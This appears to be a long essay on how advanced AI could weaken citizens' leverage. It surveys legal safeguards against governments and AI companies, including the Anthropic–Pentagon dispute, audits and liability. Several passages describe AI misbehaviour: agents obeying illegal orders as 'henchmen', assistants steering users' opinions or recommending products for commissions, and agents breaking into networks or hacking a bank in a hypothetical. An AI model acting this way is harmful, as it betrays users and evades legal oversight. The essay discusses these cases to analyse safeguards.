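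If AI money arrived now, established democracies would have the advantage of already having democratic institutions. People in countries without such institutions would have to build them after their rulers had lost much of the incentive to allow it.

But Norway's government still needs its people, so its example doesn't show that a democracy can survive without needing them. Oil provides only about 30 percent of the state's revenue, and Norwegians earn and pay most of the rest. They also serve as nurses, officials and soldiers. Even Saudi Arabia needs people to run its oil industry and guard its palaces. Oil can make a government less dependent on taxpayers, but advanced AI might make it less dependent on employees as well. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and educate workers for them. For both reasons, Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse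 to be stronger than the resource curse.

### Votes, courts and ownership

People have power through their votes as well as their labour. A retired person's vote counts as much as an engineer's, and voters could require a government to share the proceeds of AI. Voting is probably the best protection available, and the evidence from oil states gives some support for this. But an election removes a government only if officials count the votes honestly and the security forces obey the winner. A leader who lost an election today would need thousands of people to help him stay in office, but he might need very few if he had machines that followed his orders.

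Courts also rely on other people to carry out their orders, such as an order that a ministry stop spying on someone. If AI systems did the ministry's work, the order would matter only if those systems were built to follow it. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could make laws so complicated that people couldn't understand or use them without its help. But AI might also make the law easier to use, since a cheap AI lawyer could help people who can't afford a human one.

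Ownership might give people a firmer hold than votes or courts do. In the most extreme arrangement Trammell and Ho consider, each citizen would own some valuable equipment and have a switch to turn it off. Citizens could then stop production together, much as workers do in a strike. Trammell and Ho admit that this "might sound cartoonish", and switches on power stations would create new dangers. Ordinary shareholders have no such direct control. They depend on courts and police to enforce their rights, so a government that controlled both could take their shares.

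Rich people also depend on one another to uphold the rules. If one cheats on his taxes, the others fund a legal system that makes him pay. Trammell and Ho see no law of nature that would stop such an arrangement from supporting everyone else indefinitely. That seems right, but it would require the rich to keep cooperating, and people without leverage couldn't do much if the rich stopped.

All these protections depend on who controls force. A government that no longer needed most people's taxes might still have to respect their votes if its human police and soldiers would refuse to help it ignore an election. If it had replaced them with machines, it might be able to ignore the votes. Automating the security forces therefore looks more dangerous than automating offices, even though offices employ far more people.

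### Will people resist in time?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the gradual accounts for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that in Kulveit and colleagues' account, each change makes the next one worse and nothing counteracts them. People have often changed the course of a technology by organising against it or refusing to use it. They also act on what they expect. For example, customers who fear that a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

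The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models and Senator Sanders's bill to take half of the largest AI companies' stock are already signs of such a reaction. Both are attempts to change course while people still have jobs and votes. Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would succeed, though, and he is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that companies made rich by AI would use their money to influence governments and public opinion. Expectations can also speed up the loss of influence. If students believe that AI will soon do accountants' work, fewer will train as accountants, and companies will have another reason to buy the AI.

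A general strike can still shut down an economy, and an army can still refuse to fire on the strikers. Both threats become weaker as companies and governments replace workers and soldiers with AI. If people's leverage comes from being needed, citizens who want lasting legal limits on the use of AI are in a better position to demand them now than they will be after it has taken over much of their work.

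## Protecting individuals from governments

Several laws already limit what governments may do with AI. If automation makes governments less dependent on people, people will have less leverage and will need these laws more. But a law protects someone only if a court or an official will enforce it against the state.

| Law | What it gives people | Who enforces it | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
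| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Article 17 | Protection from arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy | National courts in some countries; a UN committee that cannot compel governments | Governments can suspend it in a public emergency |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Remedies when a state's use of AI violates their rights | The member states themselves | National security and defence |
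| EU AI Act, Article 5 | A ban on certain uses of AI | National regulators and courts | Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Freedom to own and use computers | Montana's courts | Narrow restrictions with a compelling purpose; federal law |

### Privacy and its three tests

Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that took effect in 1976, forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with anyone's privacy, family, home or correspondence. The word "arbitrary" is important because reading everybody's messages could still violate the treaty even if a parliament had legalised it.

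Human rights bodies apply three tests to government measures that intrude on privacy. A clear, published law must authorize the measure (legality). The measure must serve a legitimate aim, such as preventing serious crime, and nothing less intrusive would achieve it (necessity). The harm to people's privacy must not be excessive for what the measure achieves (proportionality).

The UN Human Rights Committee, a group of 18 experts, reviews how governments apply the Covenant. It hears complaints from individuals only against states that have accepted a separate protocol, which the United States has not. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but never ratified it. The Committee therefore has little power over the two countries with most of the frontier developers.

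Europeans have a stronger court, the European Court of Human Rights, which can issue binding judgments under a similar privacy right. In 2021 it accepted mass interception of internet traffic in principle but found that Britain had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had approved its agencies' interception beforehand. The ruling came eight years after campaigners brought their complaint, which is a long time to wait for protection when AI changes every few months.

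### A register of people who rent compute

Suppose a government wants to know who could train a dangerous model, so it requires everyone who rents large amounts of compute to register under their real name. A high threshold might be 7 million GPU-hours a month, or nearly 10,000 H100s running day and night. That much compute costs about $14 million at $2 per GPU-hour and provides about 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. A low threshold might be 100 GPU-hours, which cost $200.

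Either version can pass the test of legality if parliament sets the threshold and specifies who may read the register and how long officials may keep the names. A ministerial order about "significant users" would fail because customers couldn't tell whether it applied to them.

The high threshold probably passes the other two tests as well. It covers a few companies that can train very capable models, and a regulator may have no other way to find out who is behind a shell company. Article 17 protects people rather than companies, and the register would reveal little about anyone's private life beyond the names of some executives.

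The low threshold would cover the student in the earlier example who wanted 500 hours to adapt a translation model, a journalist searching leaked documents and an opposition party running its own chatbot. The government could correctly answer that misuse doesn't always take much compute, and that a customer could split a large job among hundreds of small accounts. But even the revoked US order's lower threshold for biological models, 10^23 FLOP, corresponds to about 69,000 GPU-hours, nearly 700 times the proposed limit. Cloud companies could instead check identities, look for linked accounts and give a customer's name to the police only when a judge orders it. If that works nearly as well as a central register, the register isn't necessary.

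The low threshold also does badly on proportionality. If it registered a million people and ten of them were planning something dangerous, software that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others would produce about 10,000 false alarms, or more than 1,100 for each person correctly flagged. The high-threshold register would list only a few dozen companies, so officials could read each company's plans themselves.

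From 2007, South Korea required people to verify their identities before posting on large websites. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule in 2012. The judges saw no clear fall in illegal posts and noted that users had moved to foreign sites. If people had to verify their identities to rent compute, they could also move to foreign providers, and those with something to hide would have the most reason to.

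A high threshold for the register may not last, because officials will want to lower it as algorithms improve. Parliament could require its own vote on each reduction, so that a minister couldn't extend the register from companies to individual citizens by decree.

### A treaty on AI and human rights

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, is separate from the European Union. It adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024 after two years of negotiations that included the United States and ten other non-members, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Countries outside Europe can join.

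The treaty applies to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state can either apply the treaty's rules or deal with the risks in some other way. Governments must keep AI from undermining democratic institutions, and their measures should reflect how likely and serious the harm is, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast. People whose rights an AI system violates must have an effective legal remedy.

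The treaty binds a state only after the state ratifies it, not when it signs. It takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The United States, Japan, Canada, Israel and the European Union have all signed. The European Parliament voted 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions, in favour of the EU joining the treaty, but EU governments still had to give final approval, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua. North Macedonia has also signed and planned to compare the treaty with its own laws before ratifying, Meta.mk reports. It is unclear whether enough states had ratified the treaty by early December 2026 to bring it into force.

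A state that ratifies the treaty can exclude its national security work, although its other human rights obligations still apply to that work. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. It has no court of its own. Member states meet to review how it is working, and a person with a complaint has to rely on national courts.

### What the European Union bans

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned some uses of AI since February 2025. Several of these bans directly restrict governments. An authority may not score people on their social behaviour and then treat them badly in unrelated areas of life. Police may not predict that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality. Nobody may build a face-recognition database by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras, or use biometric data to infer a person's political opinions.

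The Act also bans police from using real-time facial recognition in public, with exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and victims of kidnapping or trafficking, to try to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in certain serious crimes. They need national legislation that allows this and approval from a judge or an independent authority. In urgent cases, they can start without approval and request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

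National regulators enforce the bans. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides how far its own public authorities can face fines. A government can therefore exempt its own police from fines.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids police from scanning the faces of a crowd at a protest to find out who came, because attending a protest isn't on the list of exceptions. But the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't apply if a domestic intelligence service uses the same cameras and software only for national security. If the service lets police use the system for ordinary crime, the Act applies.

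Governments have some good reasons to want such exemptions. A spy agency can't publish its methods, and EU members have kept responsibility for their own security. Without the exemptions, many states would probably have refused to sign the Framework Convention or agree to the Act. But a government usually describes its opponents as a security threat before it spies on them, so the exemptions are widest where people may most need protection. The European Court of Human Rights can still examine security measures, as it did in the British case, but people first have to find out about the surveillance.

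### Making abuse harder to carry out

A government acting in bad faith may ignore all these laws. Other safeguards are meant to make illegal orders harder to carry out, or at least harder to hide.

Countries can split authority over the most capable systems among several institutions. A ministry might run a system but need a judge's approval for each surveillance operation, while a parliamentary committee could stop the system. A leader who wanted to misuse it would then need help from people with different loyalties. This works less well if the same leader appoints them all, or if approval becomes routine. The secret court that authorises American foreign-intelligence surveillance rejected 11 of about 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012. The government may have prepared its requests carefully, and judges required changes to some, but the low rejection rate suggests that a court that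 hears only one side will rarely refuse.

Judges and legislators also need to know what a system did. The system could log every instruction, including which official gave it and under what law, and immediately send copies to a court and a legislative committee. Each entry can contain a code calculated from the previous entry, so deleting one leaves a detectable mismatch. A government could evade this by running a second system without a log. Chip registries and power records might help inspectors find a large unlogged system, but probably not a small one.

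A government can also act against the people who oversee it. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly accessed files of Senate staff investigating the agency's treatment of prisoners. A log of AI surveillance would be an even more tempting target because it would show what the overseers knew.

Refusals could also come from the AI system itself. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should build AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them. They call agents that obey such orders "AI henchmen". The threat of prison can deter a human official from breaking the law for a superior, but it doesn't deter an AI agent. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for lawful AI is especially strong in government, where an agent could help officials abuse the power of the state.

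A minister might order a tax agency's AI system to audit everyone who gave money to the opposition. A law-following system should refuse and record the order. But the minister could instead supply a list of 400 names without saying where it came from. The system might then be unable to tell that the order was illegal, though with access to the donation records it could notice the pattern. Laws can also be unclear, and a system that refused every doubtful instruction would be useless. Refusing only plainly unlawful orders would avoid this problem but allow more abuses.

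A bad-faith government can get around law-following AI by retraining the model to obey illegal orders, if it has the weights, or by making the abuse legal, if it controls parliament. Law-following AI therefore works best against officials who want to break a law they can't change and who lack the skill or time to alter the system, as in many coup plots.

Courts, auditors, legislators and opposition parties could also get access to AI as capable as the government's. A small committee could then search millions of log entries or check a new bill for hidden dangerous powers. But the executive shouldn't control the supply. In August 2025 the US General Services Administration, an agency that answers to the president, announced an agreement to provide Anthropic's Claude models to all three branches of government. Six months later, the agency suspended Anthropic's models on its own AI platform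 as soon as the president ordered agencies to stop using them. If a legislature buys its own computing, the executive is less able to cut it off or read its queries.

Governments need to install most of these safeguards before a leader who wants to abuse AI takes office, because such a leader has little reason to set up a log of abuses.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Some companies have tried to restrain governments through the terms on which they sell AI. The best test so far is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the dispute in detail.

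The department began using a version of Claude for national security customers in March 2025 and agreed that July to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. The usage policy allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control lethal weapons without people. It also said that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address.

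On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or possibly use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts.

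In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair procedure and exceeded its powers under the law on supply chain risks, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system. She noted that the day after the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a senior defence official told the company "we are very close here" on a new contract, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

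The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but said the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" isn't the kind of risk the law covers, as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports.

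The courts also described the restrictions differently. Lin found that the usage policy was purely a contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude, and it couldn't change or switch off a model after delivery. The Washington majority stressed that the company trains Claude to refuse some tasks and feared it might extend this to tasks the department considered necessary. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a supplier can build refusals into its next model even if it can't change the current one, although the department tests each new model before using it.

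The department's supporters have a reasonable democratic argument. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A company might also use that control to impose limits that most citizens would dislike. These are good reasons for the department to buy from someone else, which Lin said it was free to do, but they don't obviously justify forbidding contractors to buy Claude for unrelated work.

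Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

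For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Defence official Emil Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Anthropic's terms did little to restrain the state. The company could refuse to remove its limits and warn the public, but it couldn't stop the department from turning to competitors, and Hegseth had told it that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Even a complete victory in court would only protect Anthropic from punishment. The government could still use another company's model to surveil Americans. The department would have more difficulty if every leading developer insisted on the same limits, but the threatened penalties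 could discourage them from doing so. Anthropic told the California court that the measures, if they took full effect, could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

The Washington ruling may also matter for law-following AI. The department said it wanted only lawful uses, and refusing to break the law is different from refusing a lawful request. But an AI system has to judge what is lawful, and a ministry may disagree. If built-in refusals can make a supplier a security risk, developers have a reason to leave them out of models for the military. Legislatures could remove that incentive by requiring such refusals in every model the government buys.

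### A legal right to compute

A government can also harm its critics by denying them computing power. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025, protects the right to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes. State and local restrictions on that right must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Legislators in other states, including New Hampshire, have proposed similar measures.

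This standard resembles the tests of necessity and proportionality but is probably harder to satisfy. If Montana itself created the compute register described earlier, a court might uphold the high threshold, because preventing a catastrophe is a compelling interest and the rule would affect few people. The court would probably strike down the threshold of 100 GPU-hours.

Under the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, someone in Montana who owned more than 16 H100s would have to move them to a monitored facility. If Congress passed a law to carry out the treaty, it would override Montana's law, but the US Constitution doesn't let the federal government order state officials to help enforce it. Federal inspectors would have to find the chips themselves, and an international agency certifying the United States would have to check whether enforcement was weaker in some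 states than in others.

A right to compute written into a national constitution would be harder to override. Courts could strike down a licensing law even after the government had promised other countries that it would enforce one. Legislators could reduce this conflict by fully protecting ordinary computing while allowing licences for very large training runs. They could also let people appeal to a judge before officials cut them off. These rules would allow oversight of frontier developers while making it harder for a minister to disconnect a newspaper.

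The right is also narrower than it sounds. Montana's law doesn't provide computing power to people who can't afford it, and companies that own data centres may benefit the most. The law also doesn't limit the computers that the government uses to watch people.

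## Protecting individuals from companies

A right to own a computer does little to protect someone who rents her AI from a company, as most people do. The company can deny or cut off her access, steer her towards choices that earn it money, and exploit what she tells it in private. It can also harm people who never agreed to its terms, for example if one of its AI agents breaks into a hospital's network.

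| What the company does | Main safeguards | Where they stand in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses or ends service | Fair terms, notice and appeal, portable data | EU law contains parts of them |
| Steers advice in its own interest | A duty of loyalty | Binds lawyers and trustees; only a proposal for AI assistants |
| Exploits private data | Limits on automated decisions, rights to delete data, legal confidentiality | The first two exist in some places; confidentiality is a proposal |
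| Harms outsiders | Liability, audits, incident reports | General liability law applies; some US states have added duties |

### Duties to serve

A business can usually choose its customers, but the law makes exceptions for services that people can't easily do without. English courts required innkeepers to take in travellers who could pay. Electricity companies generally have to connect any household in their area and warn it before cutting it off. In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed a "Right to AI" and compared it to electricity and internet access, as Weeks describes. Taken literally, the comparison would make OpenAI a kind of utility whose terms a regulator would oversee.

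Under a fair-access duty, an AI company would publish its terms and offer them to all similar customers, including its competitors. Before ending a customer's service, it would give notice and reasons, and the customer could appeal to an employee with the power to reverse the decision. The company would also have to hand over the customer's data in a form that another supplier could read. Files and conversations are easy to move, but instructions written for one company's model may work badly on another's.

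A company that finds a customer using its model to attack banks shouldn't have to give 30 days' notice before suspending the account, because the attacks could continue in the meantime. It could suspend the account at once and still let the customer download ordinary files and appeal afterwards.

Human review also costs money, though probably not much for a large company. Suppose a company with 100 million customers closes 0.1 percent of accounts a month, a tenth of those customers appeal, and each appeal takes 20 minutes. It would need about 21 full-time reviewers. A start-up might find review harder to afford, so the duty could apply only above a certain size.

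### One closed account in three places

A translator who works alone pays $20 a month for an AI service. Her account holds her clients' glossaries and an agent that answers enquiries. While she is travelling, the company's fraud software detects logins from three countries and closes the account. She loses about $300 a day.

In the European Union, a person's best claim against a company's automated decision comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law allows them or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

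The company might say that an employee approved the closure. Uber made a similar argument after closing drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's employees had played little more than a symbolic part in the decisions, and that losing an account affected the drivers significantly. The ruling would help the translator, who also lost her income, but it came more than two years after the drivers went to court in 2020.

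She can also demand an explanation of the decision and a copy of the data she provided. The company normally has a month to answer, and by then she will have lost about $9,000. The copy should include any personal data in her files, but it may leave out text that the model wrote for her and glossaries that contain no personal data. If the company broke the regulation, she can claim compensation.

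She still might not get the account back. Article 22 regulates how a company decides, not whom it must serve, so a human reviewer could keep the account closed. The GDPR also protects only people, so a registered company in her position couldn't use it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

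The translator has less legal protection in California. On 30 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). The law doesn't protect her because she is a customer, although she has lost her income just as a dismissed worker would. She would probably do no better in Colorado, whose 2024 AI law was written to cover decisions on employment, housing, credit, insurance and education, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

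California's privacy law lets her request a copy of her personal information, but she has to rely mainly on the contract to recover her losses. AI companies' terms often limit their liability to roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. She paid $240, which is less than she loses in a day. Many companies also require customers to take disputes to private arbitration.

A person in a country with no AI law may still have rights under a general data protection law. Brazil's, for instance, lets people request a review of an automated decision, though it doesn't require a human reviewer. Without such a law, a person has only the contract, which may send them to a court or arbitrator abroad, where a lawyer could easily cost more than they could win.

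Wherever she lives, a backup of her glossaries and an account with a second supplier would help her sooner than a lawsuit.

### Separating chips, clouds and models

Switching suppliers protects people only if the suppliers are independent. Google designs chips, rents out computing power and sells models. A developer that rents Google's chips therefore competes with its own supplier, and Google could serve its own models first or learn about a rival's plans from its orders. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission warned in January 2025 that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could make it harder for developers to switch and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers.

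Competition authorities can require a cloud company to offer rivals the same terms as its own model developers, or to make it easier for customers to leave. The EU's Data Act caps the notice customers must give at two months and, from January 2027, bans charges for switching. The strongest remedy, structural separation, would forbid one company from owning chips, clouds and models together. In 1906, the US Congress similarly barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. A separated cloud company would have no model of its own to favour, although it might still depend on Nvidia for chips.

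The companies' main defence is that frontier AI needs scale. Clusters cost billions of dollars, and a company with other profitable businesses can pay for them and design its chips and models to work together. A few large developers may also be easier to inspect than many small ones, and a developer with a comfortable lead can pause for safety tests without falling behind.

OpenAI and Anthropic both reached the frontier while renting nearly all their compute, which weakens the argument about investment. But some of their money came from cloud companies, and strict separation might forbid that funding too. The safety argument is stronger against breaking up model developers than against separating them from cloud businesses. If Google had to sell its cloud business, there would be as many frontier developers to inspect as before.

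Courts may be reluctant to force companies to sell parts of their business. In 2024 a US judge found that Google had an illegal monopoly in internet search, but in 2025 he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Instead, he banned exclusive distribution contracts, including for Google's Gemini AI app, and ordered Google to share some data with competitors.

### A duty of loyalty

Competition doesn't protect people from bad advice that they can't recognise. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Its suggestions influenced what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

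A company could use the same kind of influence to make money. Suppose an assistant can recommend either of two equally good insurance policies. One costs $900 a year. The other costs $1,000, and its seller pays the AI company a $150 commission. If the law required only disclosure, the assistant could recommend the more expensive policy and mention the commission in small print. Under a duty of loyalty, it would have to recommend the cheaper one.

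In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), the American law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a duty of loyalty for companies that hold people's data. Applied to AI assistants, this duty would forbid a company to design or train an assistant to work against its user's interests. A user could sue without proving that the assistant had said anything false. Auditors could test for disloyalty by asking the same 1,000 questions with and without a commission on offer. If the assistant recommended the more expensive insurance policy 10 percent of the time without a commission and 40 percent of the time with one, the company would need to explain the difference.

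Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised an earlier version of the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that managers already owe duties to shareholders and can't be loyal to users whose attention and data they sell. This objection is strong against assistants that advertisers pay for but weaker against those that users pay for, because courts punish law firms for betraying clients even though those firms also want profits.

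When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised that ads would not influence the answers. A duty of loyalty would let users enforce promises like that. The duty would need limits, because an assistant that served only its user might help that user cheat other people. The EU already bans manipulative AI that causes significant harm, but the ban would probably not cover the commission in the example, which costs a customer $100 a year.

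### Confidential conversations

People tell AI assistants about their illnesses, debts and marriages. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed out that the law doesn't protect these conversations as it protects those with a doctor or lawyer, and said it should. Two months earlier, a judge in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* had ordered OpenAI to keep even chats that users had deleted. OpenAI therefore had its own reasons to want such protection, but the order also showed that a person's private conversations can become evidence in a dispute between two companies.

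Legal confidentiality for AI conversations would normally prevent courts and police from obtaining them from the user or the company. Lawyers' confidentiality has an exception for clients who seek help with a crime, and many US states require or allow therapists to warn people whom a patient threatens. AI conversations would need similar exceptions.

Individuals would also need protection from the company itself, which keeps a record of every word. Keeping conversations out of court wouldn't stop the company from using one about debt to sell loans, so the law would also have to restrict the use of conversations for advertising and training. Yet a company that couldn't look at conversations would miss people planning attacks. A compromise would let software scan for signs of serious misuse, let employees read only the conversations it flagged, and require a judge's approval before police saw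 them, except in an emergency. The right to confidentiality should belong to the user, because a company whose model had given someone dangerous advice could otherwise use it to hide the evidence.

Another of California's new laws, SB 923, lets people ask a business to delete information it collected about them from other sources, as well as information they gave it directly, Mondaq reports. This helps with stored records, but removing what a model has already learned from the data is much harder.

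### Making companies pay for harm to outsiders

Outsiders can't protect themselves by choosing another supplier, but liability can give a company a reason to consider them. Suppose a $2 million precaution would remove a 1 percent chance that a model causes $500 million in damage. The expected damage is $5 million, so a company liable for all the damage would save money by taking the precaution. If the company had only $100 million, its expected payment would be only $1 million, and skipping the precaution would be cheaper. Compulsory insurance could fix this, although no insurer could cover the worst disasters that people fear from AI.

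Victims suing for negligence must also prove that the company was careless, and the company usually holds the evidence. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. Revised EU rules, which member states must apply to new products from 9 December 2026, treat software, including AI, as a product. An injured person still has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can presume the defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The rules cover only individuals, and mainly injuries and damage to private property, so the translator couldn't use them to recover her lost income.

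Audits and incident reports are meant to find problems before anyone has to sue. Illinois was the first US state to require audits of frontier developers, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). From 2028, companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue must hire independent auditors every year. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not punish employees who report dangers to regulators.

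The law applies to any developer whose models people in Illinois can use, wherever the company is based, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). OpenAI endorsed the law. The auditors mainly check whether a developer follows the safety plan it wrote, so a company with a weak plan could pass. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The maximum penalty for a first violation is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company that has to hire auditors.

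The Illinois law also does little about everyday harm. Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a "catastrophic risk" means the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Harms such as a closed account or a biased recommendation fall far below that threshold.

One of California's new laws requires independent child safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots, Mondaq reports. Unlike Illinois, California doesn't require frontier developers to hire auditors, but it has begun to regulate auditors. Under two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September, auditors may not check their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the matter at the audited company in the previous 12 months, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*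 (2026). From 2029, only registered auditors may do this work, and the public will be able to report their misconduct, according to the bill summary published by CalMatters, a Californian news site.

CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, as saying that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework". Californian law still lets frontier developers assess themselves instead of hiring an auditor. Their main incentive to hire one is that, if someone sues over harm from a model, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This could reward careful companies, but it could also help a careless one that found a lenient auditor.

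### What six companies promised the White House

The federal government has asked companies for promises instead. On 29 September President Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and assistance with biological or chemical weapons. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, an outside auditor would assess it, and an independent committee of the board would oversee them all.

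Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the Accord is voluntary and says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same ideas. The Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so each company can hire a different auditor to run different tests. It also doesn't cover account closures, disloyal advice or private data.

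On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and "aim to" have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The public can at least check whether they meet these deadlines.

Voluntary commitments may also matter in court. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) suggests that they can gradually shape what people consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign them. After an attack by an AI agent, a victim could argue that the developer was careless by the industry's standards because it had no outside auditor.

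The signatories will also meet regularly to set standards, which could conflict with competition law. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The suspicion is reasonable, because rivals who agree to slow down may also be agreeing to spend less or to keep newcomers out. Legislators could allow joint work on safety tests, with a regulator present, while forbidding agreements on prices or customers.

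### A hacked bank in Barbados

Small states face these problems with less bargaining power than many companies have. At the Bridgetown summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that a frontier laboratory should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She said the right to cut off the laboratory's models in an emergency had to be "a condition of the sale", according to a UN News report carried by allAfrica.

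The bank attack is hypothetical. Joseph (2026), in *AI no immediate threat to financial system, CBB report finds*, reports that Barbados's financial regulators have found no measurable evidence that AI currently threatens the country's financial system as a whole, though they want closer monitoring. But AI agents have already broken into organisations elsewhere, so it makes sense to ask who would pay for the damage.

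Suppose an American laboratory's AI agent takes $20 million from a bank in Barbados. If the bank was never the laboratory's customer, it hasn't accepted any terms that limit damages. It still has to prove which agent took the money and whether the laboratory, a customer who instructed the agent, or both were at fault. A Barbadian court might order the laboratory to pay, but if the laboratory has no property in Barbados, the bank must persuade an American court to enforce the order. Barbados could avoid this by requiring companies that sell AI there to carry insurance and accept the authority of its courts, but it couldn't impose those conditions on a company that sold nothing in the country.

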